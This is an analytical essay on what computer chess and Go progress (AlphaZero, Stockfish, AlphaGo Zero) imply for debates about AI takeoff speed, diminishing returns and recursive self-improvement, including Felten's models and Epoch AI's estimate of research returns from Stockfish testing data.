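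The search then tests the network's move ratings by running 800 simulations for every move of a training game. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. At the end of the line, the network estimates how good the new position is, whereas older Go programs would have finished the game with random moves. The program then counts how often it tried each move, and these counts are usually a better guide than the network's initial ratings.

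Suppose the program faces the same choice as in the earlier example of tree search, between a pawn capture that loses the queen, a quiet rook move and a knight check that wins a rook:

| Move | Network's first guess | Simulations | Share of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | 50% | 160 | 20% |
| Quiet rook move | 30% | 80 | 10% |
| Knight gives check | 20% | 560 | 70% |

The program picks a move with these new probabilities, so it will probably give the check, and plays on to the end of the game. Training then changes the network to make this quantity smaller:

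loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network gave the position, p is its list of first guesses, and π is the list of shares from the search. The last term discourages very large numbers inside the network. If the network valued the position at 0.1 and the program won, the first term is 0.81 and the second is 1.39, for a total of about 2.2 without the last term. If the network had instead valued the position at 0.5, with first guesses of 30, 15 and 55 percent for the three moves, the total would be 1.1.

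The program plays its next games with the improved network, which makes the search stronger and gives the network better search results to learn from. Its developers supplied the rules of chess, a board laid out as a grid, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on game length, but did not tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

The kind of search matters too, because networks sometimes misjudge a position badly. A traditional engine takes the best score it can force, so one large error can decide its move. AlphaZero averages the values of all the positions it reaches after a move, so the errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggest this as one reason their network succeeded, when earlier networks used with traditional searches could not compete with fast hand-written scoring rules.

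### Nine hours on 5,000 chips

AlphaZero's chess training run lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games, about 1,360 a second. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games, and a smaller number of newer TPUs to train the network. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after about four hours of training, in test games played at one second a move.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the four-hour figure "highly misleading" because of all this hardware (Doggers, *AlphaZero Chess*). Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to play the same games. That is still far less than 49 years, but playing them would have taken too long on the much slower computers of the 1990s.

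Training hours are also an unreliable measure. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The final article, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), gives 30 hours for the same milestone, and the full Go run grew from 34 hours to 13 days. The chess times stayed the same, and the article adds that separate training runs gave similar results, so the fast learning was repeatable.

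### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero won the first match by 28 games to none, with 72 draws. Romstad objected to almost every setting. The programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, a feature its developers had put a lot of work into. Stockfish was also a year-old version, running more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, with far too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a computing theory blog, adds that Stockfish had no opening book and no tables of perfect endgame play, although a reader replied that the preprint doesn't mention either.

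DeepMind answered most of these complaints in a longer match, published in *Science* in December 2018. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the new settings for Stockfish's memory and endgame tables:

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
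| Endgame tables | apparently none | up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead by the Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

AlphaZero's lead was about half as large under the better conditions. Some of the drop may come from the slower games, since strong engines draw more often when they have more time.

AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that with the book, Stockfish finally won a substantial number of games in which AlphaZero played Black. DeepMind added some randomness to AlphaZero's openings for that match to avoid repeated games, and AlphaZero lost some games as a result.

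The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had a different complaint, that AlphaZero was using Google's supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. This confuses the hardware used for training with the hardware used in the matches, where AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, compare the speed of one such chip to that of a graphics card anyone could buy. No machine would be neutral for such a match, however, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero plays poorly without them or similar hardware.

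### A small lead in points

The Swedish list gained about 48 points a year in that period, so AlphaZero's lead equals about two years of progress judging by the first match and one year judging by the second. AI Impacts' method for measuring jumps would subtract a year, because the Stockfish version AlphaZero played was already a year old. That leaves between zero and one year, much less than the four years of the 2008 jump.

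The rating formula may understate AlphaZero's lead, because so many games were draws. AlphaZero won 96 percent of the 161 decisive games in the second match. If only those games counted, its lead would be about 565 points. *Truth From Zero?* estimates that even perfect play would rate no higher than 3500 or 3600, since a slightly randomized version of a top engine should be able to draw some games against any opponent. If so, no program could have led Stockfish by much.

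AlphaZero's lead also looks larger in computing power than in rating points. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and chess24 reports that it lost only when it had a thirtieth. Those handicaps equal three to five doublings in speed. If hardware speed doubles every two years, AlphaZero could have matched Stockfish on chips seven to ten years behind the ones it had. That lead equals only 52 rating points because each doubling adds only about 11 to 16 points at this level, much as in Stockfish 8's deepest searches.

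The same program did much better in shogi. It scored 91 percent against Elmo, the computer world champion, for a lead of about 400 rating points. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁷¹ in shogi and 10⁴⁷ in chess. Shogi also has few draws, and its programs had only recently started to beat human champions, so there was more room to improve. A self-play program's lead therefore depends heavily on how good the existing programs are, and chess programs were already excellent.

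DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so it does not appear on the public rating lists. Romstad thought volunteers might reproduce it by pooling their computers, and they did so with Leela Chess Zero, which later led the Swedish list. By then Stockfish had also adopted a neural network, and the leading engines were within a few dozen points of each other.

### The research behind the run

AlphaZero's developers had decades of work to build on. Silver and colleagues list earlier programs that learned to judge chess positions:

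| Program | Published | How it learned | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess | 1995 | Predicting the results of games | Won 13% of games against GnuChess |
| KnightCap | 2000 | Playing strong computer opponents | Human master |
| Meep | 2009 | Self-play from random settings | Beat international masters in 13 of 15 games |
| Giraffe | 2015 | Self-play | About international master |
| DeepChess | 2016 | Studying expert human games | Strong grandmaster |

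Counting from NeuroChess, learning programs took 22 years to climb through much of the human range, a little under half the time that programs with hand-written rules needed. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because they started with much faster computers and all used traditional search methods that chess programmers had already developed.

A program went from helpless to superhuman in a few hours, faster than any outside body could have reacted, and this may still alarm someone who worries about a sudden takeoff. But neither AlphaZero nor AlphaGo Zero was the first program to surpass people at its game. Chess engines had been ahead for 11 years when AlphaZero appeared, and AlphaGo had beaten the top-ranked Go player in May 2017, five months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Both programs quickly covered a range that earlier programs had covered slowly. A fast training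 run would make a takeoff sudden only if it carried the best system in the world through the human range, with nothing almost as good already in use.

A program could cross the human range quickly once a method exists. AlphaZero needed only two hours to pass Elmo at shogi, using the same settings as for chess apart from some adjustments to its training. If somebody invented a new board game, the first serious program for it might well pass every human player on its first day. The chess record is a poor guide to such a case because it includes the time people spent inventing the methods.

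### Christiano's estimate for Go

Go is a better example of fast progress, because DeepMind's programs did take computers past the best human players. By Grace's estimate, Go programs needed more than 30 years to cross the human range, but they covered the last part of it very quickly. AlphaGo learned from millions of human moves before it improved through self-play. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol the following March. AlphaGo Zero then started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that the program reached superhuman level in a couple of days, after five million games. DeepMind (2017) adds that it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

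In his September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to estimate how many years of ordinary progress DeepMind's Go programs represented, starting with their strength in handicap stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. DeepMind's ratings put the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones above the best programs of 2012, roughly the gain expected from four years at that rate. The best later version was another eight stones stronger, and after allowing for hardware, he guessed it was about six years ahead of the trend.

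He then repeated the calculation in Elo points. He called the program AlphaZero, but the ratings he cited were AlphaGo Zero's:

| Step | Years ahead |
|---|---|
| 3,200 points above the 2012 level, at 200 points a year | 16 |
| Subtract the 5 years that had passed | 11 |
| Subtract at least 2 years for faster hardware during play | 9 or less |
| Allow for self-play exaggerating differences at the top | 7 to 9 |

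His final answer was nevertheless about ten years, just above the range he had worked out. He called this his best guess "all things considered" and gave no further calculation.

The result is fairly sensitive to the earlier pace. Christiano's conversion equates one stone with 230 points, so a gain of one stone a year would reduce the 11 years in the second row to nine. Thompson and colleagues' average of 84 points a year for Go looks much slower, but their scale may give fewer points to a stone, so their average can't simply replace the 200 points a year. Christiano also subtracted only the effect of the hardware AlphaGo Zero used while playing, not that of its training, which used far more computing power than any earlier Go project had.

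Most of the lead appeared after AlphaGo's match against Lee. On DeepMind's graph, the version that beat Lee is rated about 3500, and *Truth From Zero?* gives 5185 for AlphaGo Zero. On Christiano's figures, the 2012 programs would then be near 2000. The version that beat Lee was about 1,500 points above them, which is seven and a half years of expected progress in four years. That put it three or four years ahead of schedule, before any allowance for hardware. AlphaGo Zero added almost 1,700 points in the next 19 months.

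Rival programs were also improving shortly before the match. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan, a very high amateur rank, on a popular Go server in January 2016. One or two people at Facebook had built another strong program. The essay also attributes much of AlphaGo's strength to its hardware.

Forecasts based on the Go trend were less consistent than Levy's forecast for chess. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was only a year too early if one counts the match against Lee. In 2014, Bostrom wrote that a program might beat the world champion in about a decade if progress continued at one dan a year, but Lee lost two years later. Both men extrapolated the same kind of progress, so the Go trend could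 support very different dates depending on which years and ranks one used.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

By October 2017, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing for about a decade over whether one AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, which Yudkowsky calls "foom". Hanson thought an AI's design mattered less than the large stock of knowledge and specialized parts that many companies would build up over time. That month, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side.

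Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. It was also simpler, with one network instead of AlphaGo's two, so DeepMind had not needed a market of companies supplying parts. Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far stronger than all of them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had not expected such fast progress and had lost money betting against it, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

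He expected the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate all its own experience. He answered that people had the same closed world and still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. In his view, anyone who expects the need for real-world knowledge to slow AI down has to assume that such knowledge is much harder for machines to acquire, and should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

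Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general tools exist. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression makes better predictions than people do in many fields. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. In his experience, useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and most of the work goes into managing that complexity. He was asking whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and a Go program could not settle that.

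A reader told Hanson that he was treating weak evidence as no evidence, since AlphaGo Zero had replaced many specialized parts with one general method. Hanson kept his position in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He agreed that AlphaGo was a "lump", a larger advance than one would expect if every research team progressed equally all the time, but he thought computing had produced lumps of that size for 70 years. He added that experienced AI researchers could list the features that made Go easier than most real tasks.

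AlphaZero beat Stockfish without using what people knew about chess, as Yudkowsky's argument would predict. But in the longer match, decades of hand-written rules and small programming tricks kept Stockfish within 52 Elo points. In chess, accumulated human work was therefore worth nearly as much as AlphaZero's learning. It was worth much less in Go, where nobody had found a good way to write down how to judge a position. Yudkowsky's case is strongest for tasks that people do well but can't explain.

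AlphaZero's success at three games with one design is harder to reconcile with Hanson's view than AlphaGo Zero's success at one. Still, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and all three games have exact rules, full information and a clear winner. Another reader of the exchange suggested a better test: whether AI systems would keep getting more capable over many years without getting more complex. General language models, which handle a wide range of tasks with a single network, are more relevant to that test than any board-game system.

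### Playing without search

AlphaZero's network suggests moves before any search takes place, so a network can also play without search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained one on ten million games in which Stockfish had scored the available moves. Without looking ahead during play, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess. Lichess ratings usually run higher than official ones, so this does not make it as strong as Carlsen. Its training also relied on search, because Stockfish had searched ahead to score the moves.

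Language models have mostly learned chess from written games, as a small part of learning to predict text. In August 2025, the data science site Kaggle held a knockout tournament for eight general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Another model, Kimi K2, lost its match because it kept proposing illegal moves. Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 was playing at about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. His estimates are rough because they rest on a few games, and newer models may be much stronger. But o3 could already solve difficult mathematics problems and write working programs when it played chess like a casual club member, so general AI became useful for work that looks much harder than chess without first becoming good at chess.

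## Do diminishing returns in chess mean that self-improving AI would slow down?

Diminishing returns in chess do not by themselves mean that self-improving AI would slow down. It would slow down if extra intelligence improved a machine's skill at designing machines as slowly as faster computers and better algorithms have raised chess ratings. Felten thought this plausible, and in his January 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog he supported it with a graph of more than 30 years of chess ratings and calculated how fast such a machine would improve.

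### From a logarithm to T log T

Felten put the mathematics in a single sentence. Let I be the machine's intelligence, and suppose the machine improves itself at a rate equal to the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = log I

Each small step dI then takes a time of dI / log I. Because log I changes very slowly, the total time needed to reach a high level I is roughly I / log I. Solving for I gives its level after a long time T:

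I ≈ T log T

T log T grows at a rate of log T + 1, and its logarithm is log T + log(log T). When T is very large, log T makes up nearly all of both, so T log T nearly satisfies the first equation. Felten called this growth "barely more than linear". A machine that starts at I = 10 and becomes a thousand times as intelligent improves only four times as fast as it did at the start.

Yudkowsky had described an even more pessimistic version in 2013, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". An AI puts work w into improving itself, gains log w, and reinvests the gain. If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908 in the first round and 6.915 in every later one, so reinvesting adds almost nothing. Felten's machine does better because it keeps working and accumulates its gains.

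Felten thought people who expect an intelligence explosion need to explain why machine design would escape diminishing returns, though he did not claim to have ruled one out. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) makes the same argument using Thompson and colleagues' figures for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Thorstad adds that if intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He invites anyone who thinks he has picked the wrong measures to name others that consistently grow exponentially.

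### Does the choice of scale matter?

Chess has such a measure already, Felten's exponential version of the Elo scale, which he calls ExpElo. Several readers raised this against him.

Changing the scale does not bring back the explosion, however. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, ten times the computing power makes an ExpElo rating only about four times as high, so returns diminish on this scale too. If a machine's pace of self-improvement followed the same rule, Felten's equation would become:

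dI/dt = I^0.6

Intelligence would then eventually grow like T^2.5, much faster than T log T, but each tenfold increase would still take about two and a half times as long as the one before. Even exponential growth would require a gain of about 120 Elo points per doubling of computing power, and Stockfish 8 gains that much only in very shallow searches.

Felten's defense of Elo in a later CITP post rests mainly on convention. A better defense is based on the quality of players' moves. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) estimated players' strength from how an engine judged their moves, without looking at who won. In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, plotted the average error per move at 36 rating levels. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line, with some noise among weaker players. For people, a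 gain of 100 Elo points therefore removes about the same amount of error at any level. But the size of each error depends on the engine's scores, which are another scale that somebody had to choose.

One of Felten's readers, Sami Liedes, thought the choice between the two scales didn't matter, because all we have is an ordering of players from worst to best. The numbers attached to that ordering are arbitrary, he argued, so their growth is no evidence of a general trend. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess" but said that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong. Another reader doubted that this helps much, because if one student gets 50 percent on a math test and another gets 75 percent, nobody can say that the second is 50 percent better at math.

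Liedes's objection is slightly overstated, because Elo ratings also predict how often one player will beat another. Felten's concession still matters, since chess was his main evidence. An Elo rating measures a player's results against other players, but it doesn't measure how quickly a machine with that rating could design a better machine.

### What a gain in ability buys

Felten's equation assumes that a machine with a given amount of design skill adds a fixed amount of intelligence each year. It could instead add a fixed percentage. That is roughly what happened with computer chips, which became faster by a similar percentage every year, although the industry needed more and more engineers to keep this up. Suppose that design skill still grows only as log I, but that it determines the percentage by which the machine improves:

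dI/dt = 0.1 × I × log I

The 0.1 gives this machine the same starting pace as Felten's when I is 10. Now log I grows exponentially, so I grows even faster than that. The table shows how many years each tenfold increase takes under different assumptions, if every machine starts at 10 and initially improves by 2.3 units a year:

| Pace of improvement | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
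| Constant | 39 | 391 | 3,909 |
| Proportional to log I (Felten) | 24 | 147 | 1,069 |
| Proportional to I^0.6 (ExpElo) | 16 | 41 | 104 |
| Proportional to I | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Proportional to I × log I | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Felten's row and the last row use the same diminishing returns from intelligence to design skill, yet progress nearly stalls in Felten's row and explodes in the last. The chess record cannot show which is closer to the truth, because chess engines did not design their successors.

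Felten considered the value of better performance, pointing out that computers had improved about ten-billion-fold under Moore's Law without making anyone ten billion times happier. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he then modeled a task in which a program's error rate falls exponentially and continues to fall after it drops below the human rate.

Suppose that a right answer is worth $10, a wrong one costs $90, and people are wrong 8 percent of the time. The average decision is then worth $2. Nobody gains by using a program instead until its error rate falls below 8 percent. If the rate halves every two years from that point, the average decision is worth $6 after two years, $8 after four and $9 after six, and can never be worth more than $10. Half of the possible benefit comes in the first two years, so the program's effect looks like a sudden step even though the program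 improved steadily.

Felten argued that the benefit soon levels off. One reader asked whether a step from "less useful than people" to "nearly perfect" might not itself be a kind of singularity if it happened in enough fields. I. J. Good's argument requires such a step in only one field, AI research. So steady progress on a measure of research skill could still lead to a sudden change in how much research is done by machines.

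### Yudkowsky's list of growth curves

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper states much the same skeptical view as Felten's, that exponentially greater investment in AI will bring only linear gains because most search problems are exponentially large. He then asked what evidence bears on it. Chess came first in his list, but other items behave quite differently:

| Process | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
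| A fixed chess program | Exponentially more computing power | Linear gains in Elo |
| Computer chips | Exponentially more money and research | Computing power that grew even faster than the investment |
| Human evolution | Time under natural selection | Large mental gains, without each one taking ten times as long as the last |
| The world economy | Exponentially growing investment | Exponentially growing output |
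| Science, on a cynical view | Exponentially more research | About the same progress each year |

All of these can be true at once because they describe different kinds of investment. Anyone who treats chess as the model for self-improving AI has to explain why it is a better model than chips. Chip engineers, unlike chess engines, design machines, which is the activity in Good's argument.

Yudkowsky thought human evolution counted against the view that linear gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. He added that most of the difference in intelligence probably comes from better brain design, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of size alone. There is also no equivalent of an Elo rating for earlier species such as *Homo erectus*, so whether evolution's successive steps were equally large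 is a matter of judgment.

He also gave a rival equation, based on chips. Suppose human researchers double computer speed every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. To write this as an equation, let y be the amount of research time that the researchers have experienced. Computer speed grows as e^y, and it also determines how fast y increases:

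dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −log(c − t), where c depends on the starting point. Computer speed is 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite at time c. If c is ten years, speed starts at 0.1, doubles to 0.2 after five years, and reaches 1 after nine years and 10 after 9.9 years.

Yudkowsky used this scenario to illustrate why faster researchers should beat the old trend. He did not expect it to happen literally, because physical limits would stop it.

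Thorstad responds to such arguments by saying that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and only an enormous increase in spending kept Moore's Law going. But with a doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold in the same period. If research effort had grown in step with the chips, it would have increased far more than the difficulty did.

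Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If computers can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects mining, energy supply and factory construction to be hard to speed up, and Yudkowsky's equation leaves them out.

Human population has grown faster than exponentially in the past, although Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* says that virtually nothing grows that way. Christiano objected in a comment that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. Thorstad uses population as a warning against extending such trends, since a model from 1960 predicted that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. Both are right about the history, since population growth accelerated for a very long time and then stopped accelerating.

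### How close are engines to perfect play?

Felten also predicted in January 2018 that chess ratings would stop rising within a few years, because the best engines were approaching perfect play. His reasoning starts from the error rate, the share of moves that are not the best available. Suppose that a player has an error rate of 1 percent and makes 50 moves per game. It then makes one error every two games on average, so Felten assumed that it plays half its games perfectly. (The exact figure is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent.)

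An engine that plays half its games without error should score half the points in those games against a perfect opponent. Even if it loses all the others, it scores 25 percent overall, which by the Elo formula puts it about 190 points behind. An engine that rarely errs therefore can't be far below the highest possible rating. Felten put that rating at about 3600 and AlphaZero's at about 3500, so at 50 points a year engines had about two years of progress left.

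The figure of 3600 came from Regan's estimate in *Truth From Zero?*. He started from Stockfish's rating of 3226 in TCEC, an engine championship, and assumed that a randomized top engine would score 10 to 15 percent against any opponent. That puts perfect play between about 3530 and 3610. But Stockfish was rated about 3400 on Felten's graph, so Felten was comparing a ceiling from one scale with ratings from a higher one. With Stockfish at 3400, Regan's assumption puts the ceiling between 3700 and 3780, which would have left six to eight years of progress at the old pace.

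Felten's forecast nevertheless fits the Swedish list, where the top rating barely rose between July 2020 and the end of 2023. But unchanged test hardware may explain part of the slowdown, and Stockfish's developers have kept measuring clear gains from each new version.

Regan's own estimate has become less precise. In his course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), he places the rating of perfect play between 3500 and 4000. He thinks it plausible that the best engines could now score 25 percent against any opponent. If Stockfish 17 can do so, no player could be rated above the 3800s.

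Regan has also tried to find the ceiling by extending the line relating error to Elo until the error reaches zero, with widely varying results. According to the University at Buffalo notes, one straight-line fit gives 3193, which is below the ratings of existing engines, and a curved fit gives about 3500. An estimate based on how often players agree with the engine gives more than 5000. In *A Strange Horizon* (2019), a different fit puts perfect agreement at about 1950, the level of a good amateur, a result Regan called "ludicrous". The engine that evaluates the moves plays at only about 3100 to 3200, so it misses many of the errors that separate stronger players.

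Perfect play may not have a single rating. Peter Gerdes, a reader of *Truth From Zero?*, pointed out that a perfect player only has to avoid throwing away a win or a draw. A player who wants a high rating should also choose moves that lead opponents into mistakes, so two perfect players could have different ratings. Regan replied that his estimate is about the highest score any player could get against a top engine. A program that scored over 90 percent against a randomized Stockfish 8 would refute it.

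If engines are near a ceiling, their recent slowdown is weak evidence about the returns to AI research. Each improvement may now add fewer points because few errors remain, even if improvements are no harder to find than before. Felten's T log T equation has no ceiling, and nobody knows whether machine design has one or how far away it is. The steady rise from 1984 to 2007 is better evidence about diminishing returns, because the best engine on the Swedish list in 2007 was more than 500 points below 3500, the bottom of Regan's current range.

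## Can the chess record test a feedback loop in which AI improves AI?

The chess record can't test such a loop, because chess never had one. The Rybka of 2006 was far stronger than the home chess computers of 1984, but none of them could write chess programs. People did that work throughout, so an engine's strength never affected how fast the next engine improved. Chess does offer unusually good data on how much a program improves when people put more effort into it. If AI did the research itself, that relationship would help determine whether progress sped up or slowed down.

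### Two histories that match for thirty years

Imagine a system that starts with a rating of 800 and gains 50 points a year from the work of one research team. With R for the rating and E for the research effort, counted in teams:

dR/dt = 50 × E

In one history, people do all the research and their number never changes:

E = 1

In the other history, the system helps. Its help equals the work of a whole team once its rating reaches 2900, and is ten times smaller for every 400 points below that:

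E = 1 + 10^((R − 2900)/400)

The rating has to stand for ability at research here, because skill at chess alone would be no help.

| Year | Rating if people do all the research | Rating if the system helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 10 | 1300 | 1300 |
| 20 | 1800 | 1800 |
| 30 | 2300 | 2306 |
| 35 | 2550 | 2575 |
| 40 | 2800 | 2944 |
| 41 | 2850 | 3091 |
| 42 | 2900 | infinite |

After 30 years the ratings differ by six points, far less than the margin of error on the Swedish list, so nobody could tell from the ratings which history they were in. By year 35 the system that helps is gaining 58 points a year, which still looks normal, and by year 40 it is gaining 114. The equation gives an infinite rating in year 42, which only means that some limit missing from it would have slowed the growth by then.

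We should expect a long, smooth rise at first, whether or not a feedback loop will matter later. Chess engines contributed nothing to their own programming, so the entire chess record shows progress without feedback. Another 50 years of the same record would not show what progress looks like with it.

The run with feedback oversimplifies by assuming that a team's work always adds 50 points. If improvements get harder to find, the system's help may only offset the added difficulty.

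### Engines that help to build engines

Engines play a part in their own development, since Stockfish's developers test each change in games between versions. But a stronger Stockfish can't suggest what to change next, and it doesn't speed up the tests, because each game still lasts a set time.

Training a neural network on an engine's output comes closer to a real loop. A stronger engine scores positions more accurately, a network that learns from those scores judges positions better, and the improved engine can then score positions for the next network. AlphaZero's self-play is a purer version of the same process. But both systems only became better at chess, and people still designed the networks and the training methods. The loop also did not visibly speed up Stockfish's improvement, since its network's lead over the old scoring method grew only at about the usual pace of progress in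 computer chess.

Bottlenecks can also end the acceleration from a partial feedback loop, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains. If AI can improve only one of two steps in training a model, progress speeds up until the other step accounts for nearly all the cost. The paper calls such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and describes these spurts as likely in AI progress, with the largest gains where people can check results easily.

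Checking whether a change is an improvement is easier in chess programming than in almost any other field. Language models can write code, so someone could let them propose changes to Stockfish and see whether it improves faster. Even that would not create a feedback loop, because a stronger Stockfish would not make the language model better at programming.

### The returns to research effort

On the CITP blog, Felten asked what would follow if designing machines were like chess. Economists have a way to put a number on that question. In 1995, Charles Jones proposed a formula for how research raises productivity, which also works for software:

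(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the program's efficiency. If A doubles, the program needs half as much computing power to reach the same strength. The left side is the rate at which efficiency grows, and E is again research effort. The other symbols are constants:

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the pace. If people duplicate each other's work, λ is lower.
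- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a program that has become four times as efficient improves half as fast for the same effort.
- θ (theta) sets the overall pace.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. If effort keeps doubling at regular intervals, efficiency eventually doubles r times for each doubling of effort.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers the case in which AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is a constant multiple of A. Substituting this into the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each gain in efficiency brings the next one sooner. Economists call this acceleration self-sustaining because it needs no additional people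 or chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

This number, r, resembles Yudkowsky's k, the neutron multiplication factor. But while the chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out when k is below 1, AI researchers keep working when r is below 1, so their progress slows but never stops.

### The estimate for Stockfish

Measuring r requires a detailed record of both effort and results, which few fields have. Stockfish has one because its developers test changes in public, on a system called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day as their measure of effort. For results, they took 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and converted the rating gains into efficiency. They counted about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency, as a major contributor to Stockfish recommended.

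They then fitted λ and β to the data, using a version of Jones's formula that allows for random variation and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020. The best fit is λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476. Doubling the number of tests therefore makes Stockfish improve about 31 percent faster, while each doubling of efficiency cuts the pace by about 28 percent if testing stays the same.

Dividing λ by β gives an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 90 percent range runs from about 0.58 to 1.07, so r could be above or below 1. Epoch AI, the research group behind both the survey and the article, calls the result "weak evidence against" an explosion, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines.

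The table shows how fast efficiency would grow if AI did all the research and the first doubling took one year. It keeps β at 0.476 and changes only λ:

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (low end of the range) | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 0.83 (best estimate) | 1.7 years | 13 years |
| 1.07 (high end of the range) | 0.8 years | 9 years |
| 2.4 (a cruder estimate) | 6 days | 2.7 years |

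Ten doublings make a program about a thousand times as efficient. With the best estimate of r, progress slows but still produces ten doublings in 13 years. With an r of 1.07, progress accelerates, but efficiency would take 44 years to become infinite. Whether r is just above or just below 1 therefore makes little difference for the first decade or so, though a value far from 1 would make a large difference.

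### How far to trust it

The r of 2.4 comes from a shortcut that economists often use when they have little data: dividing the growth rate of the results by the growth rate of the effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. The shortcut works if both have been growing steadily for a long time. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, because a constant amount of effort also brings progress. If the number of tests had stayed the same while efficiency grew, the shortcut would have given Stockfish an infinite r.

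Erdil and colleagues also checked whether testing affected the pace of progress. A version of the formula in which effort makes no difference fit the data significantly worse. When they fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the data, the version with effort assigned the remaining results about 16 times the probability that the other version did. They consider this weaker evidence than they would like, because volunteers may lend more computers when there is a promising new idea for Stockfish, in which case progress would also cause testing. They found no good way to correct for this, and the error could go in either direction.

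The conversion from ratings to efficiency matters at least as much. If doubling efficiency adds fewer than 99 points, the same rise in rating represents more doublings, and r goes up in proportion. Under the common rule of 70 points per doubling, r would be about 1.17. Other evidence suggests a lower r. Stockfish's own tests found a 631-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which converts to an 82-fold gain in efficiency at 99 points per doubling. But hippke's experiment with the two versions found only a 32-fold gain, which would lower r to about 0.65. The uncertainty about how many points a doubling adds is enough to move r across the threshold, and the standard error doesn't include it.

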